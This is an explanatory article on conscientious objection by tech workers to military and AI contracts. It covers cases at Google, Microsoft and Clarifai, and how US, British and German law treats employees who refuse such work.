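# Conscientious objection by tech workers to AI and military projects

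## What counts as conscientious objection at work

Conscientious objection at work means refusing assigned work because one believes it is morally wrong, while trying to keep one's job. The term comes from military service, where it covers conscripts and soldiers who refuse to fight on grounds of conscience. In the technology industry, the best-known cases involve engineers who refused to help build systems for armed forces. People also use the term loosely for almost any protest by tech workers against their employer's customers, which obscures differences that matter to both workers and employers.

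### The air-gap refusal

The clearest case took place at Google in early 2018, when nine software engineers in the company's cloud division refused to build an air gap. This security feature physically separates one customer's data and computing from those of other customers, who normally share servers. According to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), Amazon and Microsoft already had certificates to hold sensitive or classified government data, and Google did not. Without an air gap, Google risked losing its chance at parts of JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth more than $10 billion.

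Four current and former employees told Bloomberg that the nine engineers were not persuaded Google should use its technology to help the government wage war. The engineers took their objections to management. One person said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, promised to postpone the air gap feature, while another said that the group got its scope reduced. Neither described a cancellation, and Bloomberg could not establish whether Google had dropped the feature or still planned to build it despite the objections. The engineers refused the work without resigning, as far as Bloomberg reports, though other employees left over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. GeekWire notes that the refusal came before the staff protests against Maven. Sympathetic colleagues called the engineers the "Group of Nine".

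### Four conditions

Conscientious objection at work has four defining features, all present in this case. The employees refused work that had been assigned to them, they did so on moral grounds, they told their employer they were refusing, and they did not quit.

A person can only refuse work that someone has asked them to do. Their moral grounds need not be religious or correct. On the usual view, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, the conviction must be sincere, serious and deep. An engineer who turns down a military project because the code is a mess or the hours are bad is not a conscientious objector. Religious grounds also qualify, and the objection can be to something other than the customer. In *AI adoption meets its first conscientious objector*, van der Luit-Drummond (2026) reports that a software engineer secured a religious exemption from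 using AI tools at work.

Openness here means telling the employer about the objection. The objector does not have to tell the press, or even colleagues. Someone who accepts the task and then secretly works slowly or lets it fail has evaded the work without objecting to it.

The last condition, meaning to stay, depends on what the employee intends, not on whether they keep the job. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), a guide to teaching ethics to mathematicians, describes how such a refusal may escalate. The employee first raises the objection with the employer or with peers, which may be enough to change the request. If not, the employer may answer that this is the job. The employee may then give in or object again, and if they object again, the employer may threaten dismissal. For someone with a mortgage or a family, the threat may be enough to make them give in. An employee who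 holds out and loses the job still counts as a conscientious objector, because the employer ended the employment.

Someone who resigns may have the same motive but does not intend to stay. *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a 2026 essay, describes a resignation by someone who could not remain at Google "in good conscience". *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit", which is escape from an objectionable state of affairs, and "voice", which is the attempt to change it from inside. Conscientious objection is a narrow kind of voice, though some objectors do not hope to change anything and want only to avoid taking part in the work themselves.

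Whistleblowing is the disclosure of suspected wrongdoing to a regulator, the press or another body that can act on it. It does not involve refusing assigned work. A whistleblower may continue to do every assigned task, and may report wrongdoing in a department where they have never worked. Many people who leak also do so anonymously, so their disclosures often lack the openness of conscientious objection.

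Workers can join a collective protest without being assigned to the work they oppose. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company's AI systems out of classified defence work. They were asking Google to refuse the work, rather than refusing assignments themselves. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* counted more than 580 signatories, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, and employees could sign without having worked on a defence project. One of their arguments was that Google cannot monitor how customers use its AI on air-gapped networks, so the air-gap technology that the nine declined to build in 2018 had become part of the case against the contracts themselves.

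Strikers withhold labour to exert pressure and, unlike conscientious objectors, usually have no moral objection to the work itself. In November 2018, Belfield recounts, 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day over the company's handling of sexual harassment. They could take part without thinking it was wrong to write search software.

The nine engineers acted as a group, so their refusal somewhat resembles a strike. Collective Action in Tech, a database of actions by tech workers, lists it as a "protest", which is a defensible label. But the engineers refused only the task they objected to. They would have been on strike if they had stopped all their cloud work until Google gave up military contracts.

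It is hard to know how often workers refuse in this strict sense. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, counted 153 actions by Google and Microsoft workers reported in American newspapers. Of these, 33 were anonymous leaks or whistleblowing, 33 were petitions or other passive internal protests, and 25 were lawsuits. Newspaper counts almost certainly miss many refusals, because reporters usually don't hear about an engineer who privately says no to a manager. The air-gap case became public only because people talked to a reporter months later.

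### Rawls on refusing an order

The philosopher John Rawls gave the standard account of how refusal differs from protest in section 56 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), extracted in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*. He defines "conscientious refusal" as declining to obey a fairly direct legal command or administrative order. The order goes to a particular person, and the authorities can see whether that person obeys. His examples include early Christians who would not perform pagan rites, Jehovah's Witnesses who would not salute the flag, and a soldier who disobeys an order he thinks plainly immoral. If a person can hide the noncompliance, Rawls calls it "conscientious evasion".

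Civil disobedience, by contrast, is a public and nonviolent breach of law that usually aims to change a law or policy. It appeals to the majority's sense of justice and rests on political principles that citizens share. Conscientious refusal need not make that appeal, and it may rest on religious or personal principles that few others hold. Refusers do not look for occasions to disobey. In Rawls's phrase, they "bide their time", hoping that the need will not arise. Civil disobedience normally has to wait until ordinary appeals have failed, but a soldier need not carry out an evil command while an appeal is pending.

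Much of this also applies in the workplace. A manager's instruction is like an administrative order because it goes to a named person, who visibly complies or does not. An engineer who asks only to be left off a project is much like Rawls's refuser, while a petitioner who appeals to colleagues and the public to change company policy is more like his civil disobedient. But Rawls was writing about citizens and a nearly just state. An employee who declines a task usually breaks no law, and can leave the company far more easily than a citizen can leave the state.

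Rawls wrote that there is no sharp distinction between the two kinds of act in actual situations and that one action may have strong elements of both. *Conscientious refusal (2015)*, an entry in a reference work on Rawls, gives the example of Henry David Thoreau, who refused to pay his tax, explained his reasons in public and encouraged others to do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that when many people refuse, their combined effect can come close to that of a protest. The Group of Nine's refusal was conscientious objection with a good deal of protest in it. Their complaint was about what Google should be doing, which is a question of company policy, and the employees who spoke to Bloomberg considered the refusal a catalyst for the larger protests that followed.

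### All war or one war

Military law also distinguishes people who object to all war from people who object to a particular one. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on this distinction in *Gillette v. United States* (1971), which joined two Vietnam War cases. Gillette had failed to report for induction into the armed forces. He was willing to fight in a war of national defence or a UN-sponsored peacekeeping war, but he thought the war in Vietnam unjust. Negre, a devout Catholic, was already in the army. After his infantry training, he concluded that his faith obliged him to tell just wars from unjust ones and to stay out of the unjust ones, and he sought a discharge when he was ordered to Vietnam.

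The statute exempted anyone "conscientiously opposed to participation in war in any form". The Court read these words to mean opposition to all war and ruled against both men, though nobody questioned their sincerity. Only Justice Douglas dissented. The Court also rejected the claim that the rule favoured pacifist religions over those with a doctrine of just war. It held that Congress had neutral reasons for the rule, chiefly fairness in running the draft.

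Critics have long disputed the rule. *Legalizing Selective Conscientious Objection* argues that the law should recognise objections to particular wars, and answers the complaint that such an exemption would be an administrative nightmare. *Gillette* interprets a conscription statute and does not address what a private company owes its staff. Its distinction is still useful because most tech objectors are closer to Gillette and Negre than to pacifists. They object selectively, refusing a particular war, customer or project.

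The best evidence on this comes from *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, a survey of researchers who publish at the two top machine-learning conferences. Of those asked about lethal autonomous weapons, 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on them. The figure was 20 percent for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and only 6 percent for military logistics, which respondents on average very weakly supported. A pacifist would not distinguish so sharply between kinds of military work. Of the researchers who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 75 percent said they would avoid it themselves if their own organisation took it up, but only 42 percent said they would resign or threaten to. The question was hypothetical, and actual refusals are probably rarer.

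Students entering the industry reason similarly. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Among those at or near graduation, 48 percent had no concern about military use of their labour and 30 percent were concerned or strongly concerned. Those who were concerned often said it depended on what their own team would be building. The sample is small and not representative, but the answers fit the way technology companies organise work. Unlike a conscript, who faces a whole war, an engineer at a company with mostly civilian customers faces one project at a time and can object to that project alone.

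General objectors exist too. Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* describes a pledge by more than 100 engineering students, at Stanford and other schools, to take no part in developing "technologies of war". Published accounts don't make clear whether the nine at Google were general objectors. They said they were unwilling to help the government wage war, which sounds like a general objection, but they refused only a single feature.

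### Hard cases

Liz O'Sullivan described herself as a conscientious tech objector, according to NPR's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons*. She worked at Clarifai, a New York company that made image-recognition software and had a contract under Project Maven. In January 2019 she wrote to the chief executive, Matt Zeiler, copying in the whole staff, to ask whether the company would vet how customers used its products. She also asked him to sign a pledge against autonomous weapons, according to her own account in the ACLU's *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work* (2019). About a week later Zeiler told a staff meeting that the technology was likely to end up in such weapons. He argued that better image recognition would save American soldiers and reduce civilian casualties. O'Sullivan quit the next day. She said in Fortune's *At Amazon, Google and More, Big Tech Employees Are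 Speaking Out* (2019) that she had to follow her conscience.

She objected openly and on moral grounds, but she did not stay, and probably no one had assigned her the work. According to UNC Alumni's *Sounding an Alarm About AI*, she was director of customer solutions, and the Maven team had begun in a closed room that she only walked past. By the definition used here, she resigned in protest. In her defense, part of her job was to explain Clarifai's product to customers, and the product itself troubled her. Someone who objects to the whole direction of a small company may have no single task to turn down, in which case the only way to refuse is to leave.

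An engineer who signs a letter against a project she does not work on is taking part in collective protest rather than conscientious objection, because she has no order to disobey. Rawls noticed the same difficulty among citizens, who often cannot directly violate a policy they oppose, such as one on foreign affairs, and must protest by other means. If a manager later moves the engineer to the project and she declines, she becomes an objector, and her earlier signature is some evidence that she is sincere.

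It is harder to classify an engineer who has a moral reason to refuse an assignment but wants to stay at the company, and so quietly asks for a transfer. Whether he has objected depends on what he tells his manager. If he says that he will not work on targeting software and would like another team, he has objected, even if only in private. If he says that he wants to broaden his experience, he has avoided the work without objecting to it, which is nearer to Rawls's conscientious evasion. He may have good reasons for that, such as a visa that depends on the job. A policy of letting staff transfer to other projects makes it easier to avoid the work without objecting, and it also means that management may never learn how many of its engineers had moral objections.

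Lastly, an engineer may write general-purpose code that the company later sells to an army. Microsoft staff complained of this in a 2019 letter about a headset adapted for soldiers. The engineer was not a conscientious objector when she wrote the code, because she knew of nothing to object to. Such ignorance is common. Zeiler told NPR that he had briefed everyone on Clarifai's military project before they wrote any code, but an employee who worked on it said that many in the room were not clear what the technology was for. O'Sullivan thought that a tech worker had "absolutely no way" to tell whether Maven was a tool for counting objects or a targeting system.

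Once the engineer knows, she can refuse from then on, for example by declining to adapt the code for the new customer. She can refuse even if the code also has civilian uses. Banks and armies both want air gaps, and the nine at Google refused to build one because they knew which contracts it was meant to win. Refusing is harder with a general-purpose model, an AI model sold for many uses, because the same engineering serves civilian and military customers. Someone who improves the core of such a model has no separate military task to decline. To keep her work out of military hands, she would have to refuse most of her job, and few employers would keep her on those terms.

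## What workers demanded at Google and Microsoft, and what changed

Most public disputes between tech workers and their employers over military work have been collective protests, and few involved conscientious objection in the strict sense. The best documented were at Google and Microsoft. In four cases between 2018 and 2026, workers got Google to give up one contract and may have helped persuade Microsoft to cut off part of a service. In the other two cases, the contracts went ahead.

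### Project Maven

The military used Project Maven's analysis of drone footage to help choose targets. In 2018 Google staff petitioned the company to drop its Maven contract and adopt a policy against building technology for war. The Next Web reports that roughly 4,000 people signed, probably about 5 percent of full-time staff, and that 12 or more resigned. No one is known to have refused an assigned task on Maven itself. The nine engineers who declined to build the air gap were objecting to a feature meant to win other contracts.

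Google's leaders defended the project at first and then gave way. They let the contract expire in March 2019 and published AI principles. The company promised not to develop AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The principles allowed other military work, and in December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

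Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, took over Google's part of Maven. Google's contract had been worth a few million dollars. The Next Web puts Palantir's Maven investment since then at $13 billion, though the two figures are probably not directly comparable.

Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, along with the pledge on surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, co-wrote a blog post that justified the change by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

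Google also made it harder for staff to organise. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said the company cracked down on internal communication after the protest, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

### Microsoft's Army headset

In November 2018 the US Army gave Microsoft a $479 million contract to adapt its HoloLens headset for soldiers, with "increased lethality" among the stated aims. HoloLens lays virtual images over what the wearer sees. The Army's version, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), was to add night vision and thermal imaging, and to be used in combat as well as training.

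The following February, a group of Microsoft workers wrote to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the president, Brad Smith. They demanded that Microsoft cancel the contract, stop developing weapons technology of any kind, and put that commitment in a public acceptable use policy, according to the full text published by Gizmodo. They also demanded that it appoint an independent ethics board with the power to enforce the policy. Microsoft already had an internal AI ethics review board, but the workers called it opaque and pointed out that it had not prevented IVAS.

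More than 50 of Microsoft's roughly 130,000 employees had signed the letter when it came out. The organisers counted over 250 signers within a few days, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella responds to Army HoloLens contract backlash* (2019). That was still only about one employee in 500. The signers declared that they "refuse to create technology for warfare and oppression", but it is not known whether any of them worked on the headset.

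Nadella turned them down. He told CNN that Microsoft had made a "principled decision" not to withhold technology from institutions that protect the freedoms people enjoy. *Microsoft workers protest use of HoloLens headsets for war* (O'Brien, 2019) notes that Smith had already published a blog post the previous October, before the Army awarded the contract, arguing that those who defend the country should have its best technology. Smith had also offered to let staff with ethical concerns move to other work.

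In 2021 the Army moved the headset into production under a contract worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. Soldiers who tested it complained of headaches and nausea, and Congress cut its funding. In February 2025 Microsoft agreed to hand the headset programme over to Anduril, a weapons company, while remaining its cloud supplier. Nothing suggests that the 2019 letter had any part in this.

### No Azure for Apartheid

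No Azure for Apartheid is a campaign by Microsoft workers against the sale of Azure, the company's cloud platform, to the Israeli military. Microsoft (2025) described Israel's defence ministry as an ordinary commercial customer that buys software, cloud services and AI services such as translation. Earlier that year, according to Fortune (2025), the Associated Press had found that an Israeli programme to select bombing targets in Gaza and Lebanon used AI models from Microsoft and OpenAI. Hossam Nasr, a software engineer who helped to start the campaign, says in *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* (In These Times) that he had not known his work was contributing to the war.

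The organisers demanded in their petition, *Microsoft: End Complicity in Apartheid and Genocide*, that Microsoft end all Azure contracts with the Israeli military and government, disclose its ties to them and allow an independent audit, call publicly for a ceasefire, and protect pro-Palestinian speech by employees.

Microsoft responded to the protests largely by firing employees. In October 2024 it fired Nasr and a colleague, Abdo Mohamed, hours after they held a lunchtime vigil at its headquarters in Redmond. *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* (O'Brien, 2024) describes the vigil as unauthorised, but the campaign maintains that it followed the rules for employee fundraising. Two more workers lost their jobs after a protest at the company's 50th anniversary celebration in April 2025. In August protesters camped at headquarters and then occupied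 Smith's office. Microsoft fired four employees that week over the protests, two of them for the sit-in, according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company's ties to Israel*. None of the eight dismissals is known to have followed a refusal to do assigned work.

The campaign came closer to conscientious objection than the other three. Its organisers said that more than 2,100 employees had signed their internal petition and more than 200 had pledged not to work on support tickets from the Israeli military (Alvarez, 2025, *How Microsoft Workers Helped Halt a Major Contract With the Israeli Military*). A support ticket is a customer's request for technical help, assigned to a particular employee, who can turn it down. The pledge only commits employees to refuse such a ticket if they receive one, and no report has surfaced of anyone refusing one.

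Microsoft changed course after a newspaper investigation. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinian phone calls. By July, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August, and on 25 September it disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Israel's Ministry of Defense.

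In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told staff why the company had made the decision. Microsoft's terms of service forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company's business records supported parts of the Guardian's account. Smith did not thank the protesters, but he thanked the newspaper because some of its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company's privacy commitments kept it from seeing.

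The protesters believe they forced the decision. Anna Hattle, one of the four workers fired in August, told Alvarez that Microsoft published the results of an earlier investigation on the May afternoon when workers delivered their petition, and that Smith held a press conference in his office within hours of the sit-in. Both incidents suggest that management was paying attention, but they are weaker evidence that the protests caused the withdrawal, since Microsoft had ordered its review before the encampment began. Months of petitions and disruption had not led Microsoft to cut off any services, and the withdrawal came seven weeks after the Guardian's story. Alvarez, who sides with the workers, accepts that Microsoft would not have acted without the reporting. The protests may still have contributed, because Microsoft could more easily have let the story pass if its workforce had been quiet.

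The withdrawal was also narrow. Julius Shan, another of the fired workers, said that the Israeli military still held more than 600 Microsoft subscriptions. The Guardian reported that much of the data had moved to Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* mentions press reports of a planned transfer to a competitor.

Microsoft published that summary in June 2026 to close the matter. Its outside lawyers had not changed their factual findings. The company promised to review national security contracts more strictly before signing them, and described a new channel for employees to report concerns, anonymously if they wish, about how customers use its technology. Davies and Abraham (2026) also reported, in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, that the inquiry had looked at conflicting loyalties among staff in Tel Aviv, some of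 whom felt torn between their duties to Microsoft and their support for the Israeli military.

The protests have continued. In July, the Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported that a Microsoft technician in Italy had resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200. In August, a year after the encampment, Nasr told KIRO 7 (*One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026) that the 2025 withdrawal was "validation that direct action works". The organisers were still calling for a complete break.

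### Google's classified contract

By early 2026 Google was supplying its Gemini models to the Pentagon for unclassified work, and the two were negotiating over classified work. The Pentagon wanted "any lawful use" terms, which let a government use a model for any lawful purpose with no further binding limits. Anthropic, a rival AI company, had refused such terms because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordering defence contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting.

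In February, about 800 Google employees and 100 OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", supporting Anthropic's position. More than 100 people at DeepMind signed a separate internal letter against the use of their research for weapons. On 27 April, another letter asked Pichai to refuse classified work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported more than 600 signers. About a third withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

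Google signed at four that afternoon, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The April letter therefore had almost no time to affect the decision, although management had known since at least February that many employees objected.

Google's contract with the Pentagon permits "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). PYMNTS quotes a clause under which the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no veto over lawful government decisions and must adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Beatrice Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a real guarantee against some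 kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google's did not. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses might undo the guarantee.

Google publicly said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). It also circulated an internal memo on military partnerships that did not mention its new agreement with the Pentagon. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that many colleagues had not heard of the deal, and that the letter had about a thousand signatures by early May.

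No one is reported to have refused assigned work over the contract. The researcher worried that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now harm people, but he worked on Gemini in general and had no military task to decline.

### How much credit workers can take

| Case | Main demand | Signatures | Refusals of assigned work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Drop the contract | About 4,000 | None reported on Maven itself | Contract lapsed; Palantir took over |
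| IVAS headset, 2019 | Cancel the contract | Over 250 | None reported | Microsoft went ahead |
| No Azure for Apartheid, from 2024 | End all Israeli military and government contracts | Over 2,100 | None reported; over 200 pledged to refuse | Microsoft cut some services |
| Google's classified deal, 2026 | Reject all classified work | Over 600, later perhaps 1,000 | None reported | Google signed the same day |

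Workers have the strongest claim to credit in the Maven case. Google abandoned a contract that its leaders had defended, and the staff revolt is the best explanation on record for the reversal. Giving up the contract also cost Google relatively little. Microsoft's IVAS contract was worth roughly a hundred times as much, and a far smaller share of the workforce opposed it, so it is impossible to tell from these two cases whether the contract's value or the size of the protest mattered more.

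Laura Nolan attributes the decline in workers' influence partly to layoffs and cost-cutting, which make people more afraid of losing their jobs. This probably matters, but the job market does not explain the whole pattern. Microsoft rejected the IVAS letter in 2019, when engineers were in great demand, but made some concessions in 2025, when they were not.

Competition among suppliers has probably weakened workers more. By May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted terms similar to Google's, so a refusal by Google would have cost it business without depriving the Pentagon of much. The treatment of Anthropic also gave executives a reason to fear refusing that they did not have in 2018. Companies can still respond to pressure, however. After OpenAI signed its deal, staff protested, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Its chief executive,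 Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Given the customer boycott, employees cannot take all the credit for this response.

The 2025 withdrawal stood apart because Microsoft already had a rule against mass surveillance and reporters produced evidence that a customer was breaking it. Management could cut off the service without conceding anything about military work in general. Google's staff would struggle to get the same result with the classified contract. The contract's limits on surveillance and weapons do not appear to bind the Pentagon, and any evidence of misuse would be on classified networks, so leaking it to a newspaper could be a crime.

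## Whether employees have a right to refuse

People use the phrase "right to refuse" for several different things that might let an employee decline to work on a contract she cannot stop. Her employer may let her change projects as a favour, which it can withdraw. The law may forbid her employer to punish her for refusing. Or a clause in her contract, or in a collective agreement between her employer and a union, may let her decline the work. At best, most tech workers have an employer who lets them change projects as a favour.

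### Microsoft's transfer policy

The best-known voluntary accommodation is the transfer policy that Microsoft announced in October 2018, while it was bidding for JEDI. In *Technology and the US military*, Smith wrote that the company did not expect all employees to support its every position, and that some, including citizens of other countries, might not want to work on certain projects. Under what he called "talent mobility", the company would support anyone who wanted to move to a different project or team "for whatever reason". He added that Microsoft often had open jobs and that its HR staff would help people look for one.

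The words "for whatever reason" are generous, because an engineer who wants to move does not have to prove a moral objection. But Smith promised only to help employees look for another job, and did not guarantee that they would get one or that it would match the old one in pay or seniority. He also did not say what would happen to someone who found no opening, or whether she would have to keep doing the military work in the meantime. The policy suits people with widely useful skills at a very large company, and would have been little help to O'Sullivan at Clarifai.

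The workers who wrote the IVAS letter the following February replied that Smith's offer ignored a more basic problem. Staff are not properly informed about how the company uses their work, and engineers cannot opt out of uses they are never told about. Some had worked on HoloLens believing it would help people design buildings or learn surgery. Once the Army had signed its contract, transferring to another team could not remove their work from the product. General-purpose models make the problem worse, since an engineer who moves from one Gemini team to another is still improving the same product.

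### American law

In every US state except Montana, employment is "at will" by default, which means an employer can generally dismiss someone at any time and for any reason unless a statute, a contract or a court-made exception forbids it. Many state courts protect employees who refuse to break the law, but building military software is ordinarily legal, so this exception usually wouldn't cover someone who refuses to do it.

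The New Jersey Supreme Court considered a refusal on ethical grounds in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980). Grace Pierce, a doctor who directed research at the company, opposed further work on a diarrhoea medicine for infants because it contained a lot of saccharin, which scientists then suspected of causing cancer. The court accepted that a professional code of ethics can sometimes protect an employee, but it held that Pierce's personal morals did not. It foresaw "chaos" if a single doctor's conscience could determine whether a project continued. This is a good argument against giving any employee a veto, but a weaker one against letting an employee step aside, because the project can continue unless nobody else can do the work.

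Employees who object on religious grounds have more protection. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to accommodate religious practice unless doing so would cause "undue hardship", and for decades many courts accepted almost any burden as a hardship. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the case of a Christian postal worker who would not work on Sundays, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that an employer must show that the burden would be substantial in the context of its particular business. Google or Microsoft would probably struggle to show that moving one engineer off a military project would be such a burden, unless she had a skill that no colleague shared.

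Title VII also protects some people who belong to no religion. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces it, counts moral or ethical beliefs as religious if people hold them with the strength of traditional religious views. The commission took this test from Supreme Court cases about conscientious objectors to the draft. Title VII does not require opposition to "war in any form", so an employee who objects only to particular wars on religious grounds, as Negre did, could qualify, although Negre lost his case to leave the army. Political, social and economic philosophies do not count. Many tech workers object that a contract makes their company complicit in a particular government's actions, and an employer would argue that this objection is political.

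In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that Indiana could not deny unemployment benefits to Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness who quit his job rather than make weapons. He did not get his job back. Thomas had made sheet steel at an Indiana foundry until his employer closed the department and moved him to one that made tank turrets. Every other department also made weapons, so he quit. He was willing to produce steel that might end up in a tank, and the Court declined to judge whether his distinction between that work and making turrets was reasonable.

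Labour law protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. It generally does not protect employees who stay at work, paid, but refuse part of the job. In 1946, a federal appeals court ruled that staff of the retailer Montgomery Ward who would not process orders from a plant on strike could walk out, but could not choose which of their tasks to perform. The law therefore generally does not protect a conscientious objector who wants to keep doing the rest of her job. The Group of Nine would probably have had a stronger claim if they had stopped all work over their own pay instead of refusing to work on a single feature on principle.

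To be legally protected, joint action must also concern the workers' own conditions, and the dismissals over Project Nimbus tested that requirement. Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract, signed in 2021, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024, employees protested against it with sit-ins at Google offices. Police arrested nine of them, and Google fired about 50 workers in the following days, none of whom is known to have refused an assigned task. A Google spokesperson said the fired workers had occupied work spaces and made colleagues feel unsafe.

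In a complaint to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), quoted by National Review, the workers called their protest peaceful and "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work". Their signs in California give some support to the claim about working conditions, since they included "end worker retaliation" as well as "no AI for military", according to a court's account in Legal Newsline. The complaint was still open in September 2025, and no ruling has come to light since.

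In *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026), a similar case, the NLRB's lawyers concluded that Microsoft had acted lawfully when it fired two employees over the October 2024 vigil in Redmond. The organisers wanted to raise awareness and money for Gaza and to get Microsoft to cut its ties with Israel. Their invitation linked to a toolkit, which linked to a petition with one demand about employee safety, but the lawyers thought this connection to working conditions was far too indirect. They also rejected an argument that the Israeli contracts might hurt Microsoft's reputation, then its finances, and then its employees' pay. They wrote that, under precedent, the law does not protect attempts to change a company's direction or product. On that reading, a protest against a military customer would almost never be protected unless the workers tied it closely to their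 own working conditions.

The memo does not bind the board (Decker, 2026), but it indicates how the board's General Counsel will treat such cases. Hugh Murray, an employment lawyer at McCarter, thinks a board under another administration could decide differently. That is plausible, since in 2021 the agency was prosecuting Google over allegations that it had fired employees for protesting against its work with the US border agency (Fortune, 2021). Google denied wrongdoing and later settled on undisclosed terms. Kathryn Spiers, one of the fired engineers, said afterwards that there was "no real recourse" against a company willing to fight in court (Masmoudi, 2022).

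Some of the Nimbus protesters are also suing under Title VII, saying that Google retaliated against them for opposing discrimination against its Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff. HR Dive reported that a federal judge let the claim proceed in September 2025. A victory would help people who complain about discrimination at work, but it would not establish a right to refuse military projects.

### British and German law

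British law protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. In *Grainger v. Nicholson* (2009), an appeal tribunal held that a conviction about climate change and the moral duties that follow from it could qualify. Tim Nicholson, a property company's head of sustainability, said his views had led to his redundancy. Under the tribunal's test, a belief must be genuine and more than an opinion based on the present state of information. It must also concern a weighty aspect of human life, be serious and coherent, and be worthy of respect in a democratic society. Pacifism would almost certainly qualify. The view that Google should not sell cloud services to Israel seems more like an opinion, although it may rest on a deeper belief about complicity in killing that would qualify.

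An employer may require work that conflicts with an employee's protected belief if the requirement is a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim. Lillian Ladele, a London registrar, refused on religious grounds to conduct same-sex civil partnerships, and lost in both the Court of Appeal and the European Court of Human Rights. An engineer who refused AI or military work would have a somewhat better case, because the refusal would not discriminate against members of the public, and a company with other willing engineers would find it hard to explain why it needed this one.

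Germany's Federal Labour Court went further in 1989. A pharmaceutical company had dismissed research doctors who refused to work on a drug that suppresses vomiting. The drug could help cancer patients, but the doctors feared that armies would use it to keep soldiers with radiation sickness fighting in a nuclear war. The court held that, when assigning work, an employer must take account of freedom of conscience, which the German constitution guarantees, and must not put an employee in an avoidable conflict of conscience. The employee has to show that the conflict is real and serious for her, but does not have to convince the judges that she is right.

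The ruling is especially relevant to AI because the drug, like a general-purpose model, had an obvious civilian use. But the court also considered whether the employee should have foreseen the conflict when she took the job, how badly the company needed her for this work, and whether more such conflicts were likely. A researcher whom Google hired in Germany while its weapons pledge was in force would therefore probably have a stronger claim than one who joined after the pledge ended in February 2025. If the company has no other suitable work for the objector, it may still dismiss her because it cannot employ her, though not for misconduct. The court took the same approach in 2011 to a Muslim supermarket worker who refused to handle alcohol.

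### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind staff in London are seeking a written right to refuse work. Their campaign began after Google dropped its weapons pledge, according to WIRED's reporting as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). On 5 May 2026, they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. They wanted the weapons ban restored, independent ethics oversight, and a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals*.

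In a vote held within the CWU, 98 percent were in favour, according to Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Workers in UK Launch Union Bid Over Military AI Deals*. But Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind employees as a whole had not voted. The bid would cover about 1,000 people, and a vote among existing union members is weak evidence of what the rest think.

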